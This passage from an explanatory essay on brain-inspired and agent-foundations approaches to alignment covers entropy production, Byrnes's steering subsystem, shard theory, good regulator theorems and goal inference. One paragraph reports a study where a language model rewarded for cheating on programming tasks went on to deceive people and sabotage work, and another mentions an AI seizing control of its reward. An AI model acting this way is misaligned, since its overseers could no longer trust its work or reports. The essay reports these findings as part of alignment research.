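If the connections are fairly similar, strengthening them takes the network from disorder, where units flip at random, to order, where they mostly settle into the same state. Entropy production peaks at the transition. This makes sense because random flipping looks much the same forwards and backwards in time, and so does a network that hardly changes.

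If the connections vary more widely, with a spread above about 0.795 for an average connection strength of 1, the network never becomes ordered. Stronger connections then make the activity increasingly predictable from one step to the next, though it still looks disordered overall. Entropy production keeps rising, far above the peak at the transition. Simulations of networks of 32 to 1,024 units came closer to the exact results as the networks grew.

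These results matter for neuroscience because some researchers had wondered whether a rise in entropy production shows that a brain is nearing a critical point, the boundary between order and disorder. In this model, a rise could equally mean that the network has moved into predictable disorder. Aguilera and colleagues recommend also measuring how unpredictable the activity is, which would distinguish the two cases.

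The network is simple, but it is a reasonable model of recorded neurons. Researchers can divide a recording into short time bins and note whether each neuron fired, which gives the same on-off data. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) describes this family of models as a long-established way to study such recordings. Estimating entropy production directly is impractical because there are too many possible patterns. For 1,000 neurons at two moments, it needs more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ probabilities. In *Inferring entropy production in many-body systems using nonequilibrium maximum entropy*, Aguilera, Ito and Kolchinsky (2025) introduced a method that uses correlations instead, such as how often one neuron's firing precedes another's. This leaves about a million quantities to fit, which an ordinary optimisation method can handle. The method gives a minimum for the entropy production, because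 the chosen correlations may miss some irreversibility. They applied it to a simulated network of 1,000 units and to a large set of recordings from living brains.

This work has no documented link to alignment, and it is unclear what link, if any, Aguilera proposed to the PIBBSS audience. An obvious use would be to compare the dynamics of artificial and biological networks. Körding's chip is a reason for caution here too. A processor can share a brain's rhythms without working like a brain, and two networks could just as easily have the same entropy production without working alike.

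### Byrnes: where would a brain-like AI get its motives?

Steve Byrnes thinks we can learn something useful about brains without solving Körding's problem. In the EleutherAI version of the talk, he told listeners that many of them could program an image classifier, but basically nobody could explain how its hundred million trained parameters distinguish dog breeds. If the brain is similar, people could copy its learning algorithms long before anyone understands how an adult thinks.

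Byrnes divides the brain into a "Learning Subsystem" and a "Steering Subsystem". The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, amygdala and cerebellum, learns from scratch. Its output is useless at first and improves only as it stores information, like a neural network that starts with random connections. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth. It supplies innate reactions and the rewards that train the Learning Subsystem, making pain feel bad and sweet things taste good.

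In *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, a version of the talk for the Foresight Institute, Byrnes says that about 96% of the human brain runs learning algorithms. By 2025 he was saying "more than 90%". Both figures depend on which regions count as learning from scratch, which is disputed. Horses can walk within an hour of birth, which might mean evolution has already trained their learning algorithms. Byrnes thinks it more likely that the brainstem and hypothalamus control these early movements while the cortex has yet to learn much. He says a few neuroscientists agree with the general hypothesis, a few disagree, and most have never considered it.

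A brain-like AI would therefore have whatever rewards its programmers chose. The same chess program could get good at winning or at losing, depending on which was rewarded. Byrnes argues that people have compassion because of innate social instincts, and that an AI would lack it unless someone added it. He cites high-functioning sociopaths as evidence that intelligence doesn't bring compassion with it, since they can run companies and do science with much the same learning machinery as everyone else.

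Nobody knows how to write such a reward. Fairly simple brainstem circuits can detect sugar, or something that moves like a snake, but detecting that a colleague has been unfair takes an understanding of people and situations that only the learning part acquires. The steering part somehow has to respond to thoughts it can't understand. Byrnes tentatively proposes that simple innate detectors, such as those for faces, help train other circuits. These eventually allow the steering part to detect when the person is imagining someone else's feelings, and to attach a reward to that.

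Even a complete explanation of human instincts would not give programmers a reward function they could simply copy, because those instincts include spite and a desire for status, and they normally develop in a human body among other people. Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous*, a podcast interview with Byrnes, distinguishes an AGI with social instincts from a "controlled AGI", whose motives would be chosen to keep it under human direction. Byrnes said in 2025 that he had no good plan for making brain-like AGI safe.

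Byrnes told EleutherAI that the work would probably be useful if AGI turns out to be model-based reinforcement learning, and perhaps not otherwise. In model-based reinforcement learning, a system learns to predict the world and uses rewards to choose among plans. In 2025 he still expected systems like today's language models to plateau before they became very powerful and dangerous. They have since improved quickly, so that forecast looks weaker. The question about rewards still applies, though, because developers now also train language models with a good deal of reinforcement learning.

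### Turner: many motives instead of one

Shard theory, which Alex Turner developed with Quintin Pope in 2022, starts from the same kind of learning but focuses on what the rewards produce. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the research centre where Turner was then a postdoc, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens whatever thoughts led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. The person then becomes more likely to think that way again in similar situations. Pope and Turner call the resulting influence on decisions a "shard".

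Their example is a baby with a pouch of juice. Reward first strengthens grabbing at the pouch, then moving around to find it, then working out where it might be. The baby develops a juice shard that is active when juice seems available. When the baby plans, this shard steers it towards plans that lead to juice, while other shards steer it towards other things. The baby never needs to know about reward, let alone want to maximise it.

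Shard theory contradicts a common worry in alignment, that reinforcement learning tends to produce a system whose only goal is reward, and that such a system might seize control of whatever issues the reward. If the theory is right, a trained system will instead have a mixture of motives that depends on what it was thinking and doing when the rewards arrived. Some of these motives might be good even if the reward was imperfect. Others might be unintended and appear only in situations the developers never tested.

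Byrnes and Turner both think people learn most of what they want during their lives, but they differ on how much the innate part has to contribute. Pope and Turner deny that human values are an incredibly complicated set of drives written into the genes. Byrnes thinks the innate rewards behind a sense of fairness or a desire for revenge must be far more complicated than any described in the scientific literature. An engineer who believes Turner would put more effort into choosing an AI's training experiences, while one who believes Byrnes would first want a better reward function.

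*Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* (2024) compares the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience. It agrees that learning often depends on context, as in conditioning, but argues that the theory neglects top-down influences, which can make learned values less tied to specific contexts. For example, someone who reads about factory farming may stop wanting meat at home, in restaurants and at friends' houses all at once, without a bad experience in each place. Shard theory can partly explain this, because shards evaluate plans using the person's beliefs about the world, so one new belief can change many decisions. It is less clear how the theory would explain a change in what the person cares about.

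According to the same critique, a dog with a human's experiences would still have quite different values. A reader replied that the comparison makes no sense, because a dog's brain would change the experiences, and that someone could assert the opposite just as easily. This is a fair objection to the thought experiment, but in making it the reader concedes that innate differences shape what an animal learns. Byrnes's example of sociopaths is better, since they are human and grow up among other humans.

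In 2022 there was little direct evidence about how this worked in large AI systems. In a study released in November 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating earned rewards. The model learned to cheat, and also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage work in other settings. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

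Shard theory explains the second half of this result well, since the same rewards for the same cheating led to different motives depending on how the model understood what it was doing. It explains the first half less well, because a habit learned on programming tasks spread to situations that had little to do with programming, and one would expect a motive tied to its original context to spread less widely.

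## When does a physical system count as having beliefs and goals?

People debating shard theory assume that a language model can have motives, but nobody has an exact test for whether a machine has any. Looking for such a test is part of agent foundations. According to *Agent Foundations*, an overview on the Alignment Forum, some researchers think alignment depends on this work, while others prefer to study current systems directly.

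John Wentworth made the case for studying this question in *AI would be a lot less alarming if we understood agents*, a twenty-minute talk to artificial-life researchers. PIBBSS later hosted a similar version. Neither version has a known transcript, but Wentworth had discussed the same questions in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*.

One of Wentworth's examples is the bacterium *E. coli*, which biologists describe as gathering information, modelling its surroundings and making decisions. To find sugar, it keeps swimming while the concentration rises, and when the concentration falls it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. This is enough to bring a whole tray of bacteria to a sugar cube. But biologists' equations for the cell describe only a large network of interacting parts, and nobody knows how to work out from those equations what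 the cell is trying to do. Wentworth thinks we have the same problem with neural networks.

Financial markets don't act as if they were maximising a utility function, a single numerical score for outcomes, even though they are very hard to exploit. Results known as coherence theorems imply that a system nobody can exploit through a series of trades must act as if it had such a function, but they assume that history doesn't matter. Suppose a group of traders holds 100 shares each of Apple and Google, and later 150 of each. The group might now value an Apple share at one Google share or at two, depending on whether the traders who like Apple got richer along the way. The same holdings can go with different preferences, so no utility function over holdings describes the group.

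The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that a very powerful AI might resemble an ideal agent more than a bacterium. Wentworth replied that we have to learn what an ideal agent is by studying real ones, and that when the theory doesn't match them, as with markets, it is a sign that the theory needs fixing.

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth argues for definitions that hold up under optimisation pressure. For example, developers might scan a network for hidden goals, using a rough definition of "goal", and retrain it until the scan finds nothing. This might remove the hidden goals, or it might produce a network with a goal the definition doesn't cover.

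### What did Conant and Ashby prove?

The Good Regulator Theorem comes from Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, which has over 1,700 citations according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*.

The theorem concerns a system in state *S*, a regulator that takes action *R*, and an outcome *Z* that depends on both. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes H(*Z*), the uncertainty about the outcome, as small as possible. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator follows a rule

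*R* = h(*S*)

with exactly one action for each state of the system.

In any given state, all the actions that an optimal regulator might take must lead to the same outcome. Suppose the system is a room that can be cold, mild or hot, and a regulator sometimes heats the room when it's cold and sometimes leaves it alone, with different outcomes. The regulator could make the outcome more predictable by always choosing the action whose outcome is more common overall, so it isn't optimal. If an optimal regulator might take several actions in a state, it can drop all but one without doing any worse, which leaves one action per state.

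Here, "model" means only that rule. "Heat if cold, cool if hot, otherwise do nothing" qualifies, though it includes nothing about how quickly the room loses heat. Conant and Ashby also acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, and call these unnecessarily complex. Because H(*Z*) measures only predictability, a heater that kept the room at exactly 50 degrees all year would get a perfect score.

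Even so, Conant and Ashby concluded that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, says their paper may have the "most misleading title and summary" he has seen on a maths paper. In the proof, the regulator has direct access to the system's state, so it has nothing to reconstruct. A regulator that simply copied the state as its action could count as a model.

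Wentworth then gives four conditions under which a regulator really does need an internal model:

- It makes the best possible decisions.
- Information arrives in at least two stages, so it has to remember something from the first.
- It stores as little as it can.
- The later information can set it many different tasks, enough that any difference in what it should believe would matter for at least one of them.

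For example, a robot sees the morning sky and has to act in the afternoon. If it will only have to decide whether to carry an umbrella, it can store a yes or a no. If someone might offer it a bet on rain at any odds, it has to store the probability of rain, because for any two different probabilities there is a bet it should accept at one and refuse at the other. It doesn't need to store anything else about the sky. Under Wentworth's conditions, the regulator's memory must be equivalent to the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives, but it can encode them in any way.

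Wentworth's result suggests that neural networks trained on complex tasks will build models of the world. One reader took it as near-proof, but real networks don't make perfect decisions, and they may have room to store much more than they need. The result also assumes a goal and shows that a model follows from it, so we can't use it to find out what goal a network has.

### Virgo: when can an observer attribute beliefs?

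Some robots in artificial-life research perform tasks with no apparent model. A wheeled robot can steer towards a lamp just because its light sensors are wired to its motors. Nathaniel Virgo allows for such cases by asking when an observer can consistently treat a system as having beliefs. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting something by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals.

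Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, start with a machine whose internal state changes when it receives an input. The observer chooses an interpretation map, which assigns each internal state a set of probabilities about something outside the machine. The map is consistent if these probabilities follow Bayes' rule whenever an input changes the state:

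P(*h* | new state) = P(*input* | *h*) × P(*h* | old state) / P(*input* | old state)

where *h* is a hypothesis about the outside world.

One of their examples is a counter that adds one for each "plus" input and subtracts one for each "minus". Although it does nothing else, the observer can treat it as trying to find out which of two sources is producing the inputs. One source gives plus 75% of the time, and the other gives minus 75% of the time. At a count of 0, the counter "believes" that each source is equally likely. Each plus is three times as likely to come from the first source, so it triples the odds of that source. The probability of the first source is 0.75 at a count of 1 and 0.9 at a count of 2. If a minus follows, the count returns to 1 and the probability to 0.75, as Bayes' rule requires.

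*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) extends this to goals. The system's actions must also be the best ones, given the beliefs the observer attributes to it. Suppose an engineer connects the counter to a valve that should be closed only if the first source is active, and the valve closes at a count of 2. If we treat each moment as a separate decision, the counter closes the valve at 9 to 1 odds but not at 3 to 1. This is the best policy if wrongly closing the valve is between three and nine times as bad as wrongly leaving it open.

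The theory rules out many interpretations, including some that it should allow. If noise can take a finite machine from any state to any other on any input, the only consistent interpretations are ones in which the beliefs attributed to it never change. This is a problem because real hardware and cells are noisy. Virgo and his co-authors suggest that a similar theory could be developed for approximate Bayesian reasoning.

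### A regulator theorem for thermostats and doorstops

Virgo and colleagues presented their extension of the Good Regulator Theorem, which uses sets of possibilities instead of probabilities, at the ALIFE conference in October 2025. An earlier paper, *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), proved a related result for controllers that can observe everything they control. The newer theorem also covers controllers that observe only part of their surroundings.

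A thermostat is a simple example. Suppose it turns a heater on at 19 degrees, turns it off at 21, and otherwise leaves it alone. The room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. Once this cycle is under way, the temperature is always 19 or 20 when the heater is on, and 20 or 21 when it is off. An observer can therefore treat "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21.

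These beliefs change in a reasonable way. Someone who knew that the heater was on and the room was at 19 or 20 would expect 20 or 21 a minute later. If the sensor then reads 21, the thermostat turns off, and the belief that goes with "off" includes 21. If it reads 20, the thermostat stays on, and the belief that goes with "on" includes 20. In that second case, a careful reasoner would know that the temperature was exactly 20, but the thermostat's belief is still "19 or 20". The theory permits this because a reasoner may forget information, as long as it never rules out something still possible.

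If the goal is to keep the room between 19 and 21 degrees, the thermostat also always "believes" that its goal is being met. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can attribute such beliefs to any good regulator, meaning any system that, from at least one starting point, can keep things within an acceptable range indefinitely. The beliefs are about the system's environment, change consistently, and always imply that its goal is met. Conversely, any system that can be given such beliefs is a good regulator. Even if the acceptable range is for the system's own body temperature, the beliefs are still about its environment.

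The theorem applies to a doorstop too. A doorstop has only one state, so it has only one belief, roughly that the door is in an acceptable position and will stay that way. This belief never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues say that the doorstop's model is trivial and may not be worth taking seriously. They account for robots that seem to have no model in the same way, but they don't yet have a way to measure how trivial a model is. We would therefore learn very little about how much an AI system knows from finding that it is a good regulator.

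*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), part of the same research programme, interprets only a system's outward behaviour, which is often all we have when we try to understand other people.

### Zhi-Xuan: inferring goals from imperfect plans

Tan Zhi-Xuan, whose PIBBSS talk was about modelling agents with bounded rationality, studies how a machine could work out what people want from their actions. This is hard because people make mistakes. A common method, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, calculates the best actions for each possible goal and assumes that people usually choose them but sometimes slip at random. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead assume that people plan only part of the way to their goal.

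The simulated person has a goal and a randomly chosen search budget, which limits how many situations the person can consider. When the budget runs out, the person follows the partial plan that looked most promising, then plans again when it ends or something unexpected happens. For each possible goal, the program simulates several such planners, compares their actions with the real person's, and gives more weight to the ones that match. It doesn't need to find a complete solution for every goal in advance.

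Suppose a woman is going either to the pharmacy (goal A) or to the post office (goal B), and we consider these equally likely. She turns into a side street. If she is going to the post office, the probability of this detour is 0.1. If she is going to the pharmacy, the side street is a mistake. An observer who assumes that she plans perfectly gives the detour a probability of 0 under A, and so rules out the pharmacy. An observer who allows that she may have stopped searching early, before noticing that the street is a dead end, might give it a probability of 0.2. Then

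P(A | detour) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 2/3

The pharmacy is now the more likely destination, and a helpful robot would tell her about the dead end instead of directing her to the post office.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their method on a maze with locked doors and three coloured gems. Each key works only once, so a player who uses one carelessly may never reach the right gem. Eight people watched ten recorded attempts, six of which were inefficient or failed, and judged every six steps which gem the player wanted. The program's judgements correlated with the people's average judgements at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for inverse reinforcement learning, even though the researchers had given inverse reinforcement learning the recorded paths in advance.

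In one attempt, the player walked past a key needed for the blue gem and had to go back for it. The people and the new program both switched their guesses to the blue gem, but inverse reinforcement learning kept favouring the yellow one because it treated going back as a likely random slip. The correlations for this attempt were 0.99 and 0.80.

This was a pilot study with only eight people, and the program could agree with human observers and still be wrong. In a separate test, five people played the maze game themselves. Three-quarters of the way through, the program ranked the true goal first 79% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. But it had to choose from a list of three goals, so it could not have identified any other goal, such as exploring the maze.

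### Demski: trusting a process you can't predict

Abram Demski's PIBBSS talk had the same title as a forum post from two months earlier. In *Meaning & Agency*, Demski (2023) begins with optimisation and treats it as a kind of "Vingean agency". The term comes from the observation that we can sometimes predict what an agent will achieve better than what it will do. For example, someone playing a strong chess program can be confident of losing without knowing which moves the program will make.

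Demski's main tool is endorsement. You endorse a process if you would adopt its conclusions as your own once you knew them. For beliefs, we can write this as

P₁(*X* | "P₂(*X*) = *p*") = *p*

where P₁ gives your probabilities and P₂ gives those of the other process. You might think there is a 30% chance that you have a broken wrist. If you would move to 80% on learning that your doctor's estimate was 80%, and would do the same for any other figure, you endorse the doctor on this question. The doctor needn't endorse you. As a comment on *Meaning and Agency* puts it, if we could only endorse things with exactly our own opinions, "we could never improve".

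The same idea can apply to goals that we don't share. If you would let the chess program choose your moves whenever you wanted to win, you have a good reason to describe it as an agent that tries to win, even if you are playing a child today and would rather lose.

Demski distinguishes endorsement from legitimacy. Any agent can endorse a process, but "legitimate" refers to processes that matter to us in particular. Similarly, any agent can have a utility function, but "good" refers to what we care about.

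### Choosing between interpretations

All these approaches face the difficulty that several interpretations can fit the same system. Suppose a second observer of the counter with the valve assumes that the two sources are right 90% of the time instead of 75%. Each plus now multiplies the odds by nine, so the counter's confidence in the first source is 0.9 at a count of 1 and about 0.99 at a count of 2. These values also follow Bayes' rule exactly. But the valve still closes only at 2, so the second observer must conclude that a wrong closure is between nine and 81 times as bad as a wrong failure to close. The two observers therefore attribute different beliefs and goals to the machine, even though they agree about everything it does.

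This kind of disagreement is harmless for anyone who only wants to predict the valve. It matters more with the pharmacy and the post office, because the woman will end up in a different place under each explanation. It also matters if a machine is going to help her, because a machine that mistakes her errors for her wishes will help her make more of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deal with the ambiguity by fixing a list of goals and a model of planning in advance, so the answer depends on those assumptions. For example, if the probability of the detour under A were 0.05 instead of 0.2, the probability of the pharmacy would fall from 2/3 to 1/3. The researchers did find that their program performed reasonably well when its model of the planner was somewhat wrong.

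Virgo and his co-authors accept that the choice is partly up to the observer, who decides where the agent ends and its environment begins, what its goal is and how it achieves it. They mention several ways to reduce this freedom, such as scoring interpretations numerically or prioritizing the goal of staying alive. The 2021 paper also suggests considering whether a designer intended a particular interpretation or evolution selected for it.

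Demski takes a similar view of history in an earlier post, *Teleosemantics!*, which proposes that a symbol means whatever something has optimised it to reflect accurately. A broken fuel gauge that reads "full" on an empty tank is still about fuel, because engineers designed it to track fuel. This would settle the case of the counter if we knew which sources its designer had in mind. The proposal is harder to apply to a neural network, because training usually rewards the network's outputs and doesn't specify what any internal state should reflect. It also still depends on an observer, because Demski explains optimisation partly through what an observer would endorse.

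Wentworth hopes to depend less on the observer. He looks for general facts about systems that evolution or training has selected, including facts about their internal structure. The repaired regulator theorem illustrates what such a fact could look like, since it determines what the memory represents but not how it is encoded. But someone still has to specify the system's possible tasks and what counts as doing them well.

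Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks we first need better concepts. *A hermeneutic net for agency* uses the example of corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it. To define it, we need to know what we mean by "trying", "flaw", "self" and "agent", and a definition of "flaw" that suits this problem may not suit another. Benson-Tilsen therefore proposes working on these concepts together, so that each is ready when we need it for another question. *We are confused about agency* links corrigibility to Demski's interest in trust, because communication concerns our trust in an AI while corrigibility concerns its trust in us. Benson-Tilsen's approach could prevent researchers from formalising the wrong idea, but it doesn't yet give them a way to choose between two interpretations of the same machine.

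Simon DeDeo's talk on explanations has no known transcript, but in work published in 2020, he and Zachary Wojtowicz argue that the qualities people value in explanations correspond to parts of Bayesian reasoning. Some of these qualities concern how well an explanation fits the evidence, and others how plausible it was beforehand. Wojtowicz and DeDeo think conspiracy theories appeal to people partly because they do very well on some of these qualities, such as tying many facts together, while doing badly on others.

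DeDeo is not known to have applied this to the problem of interpretation, but it gives a sensible answer for the doorstop. A belief about the door would explain everything the doorstop does, but its being a heavy wedge explains the same behaviour more simply. The counter remains a problem because its two interpretations are about equally simple and predict exactly the same behaviour.
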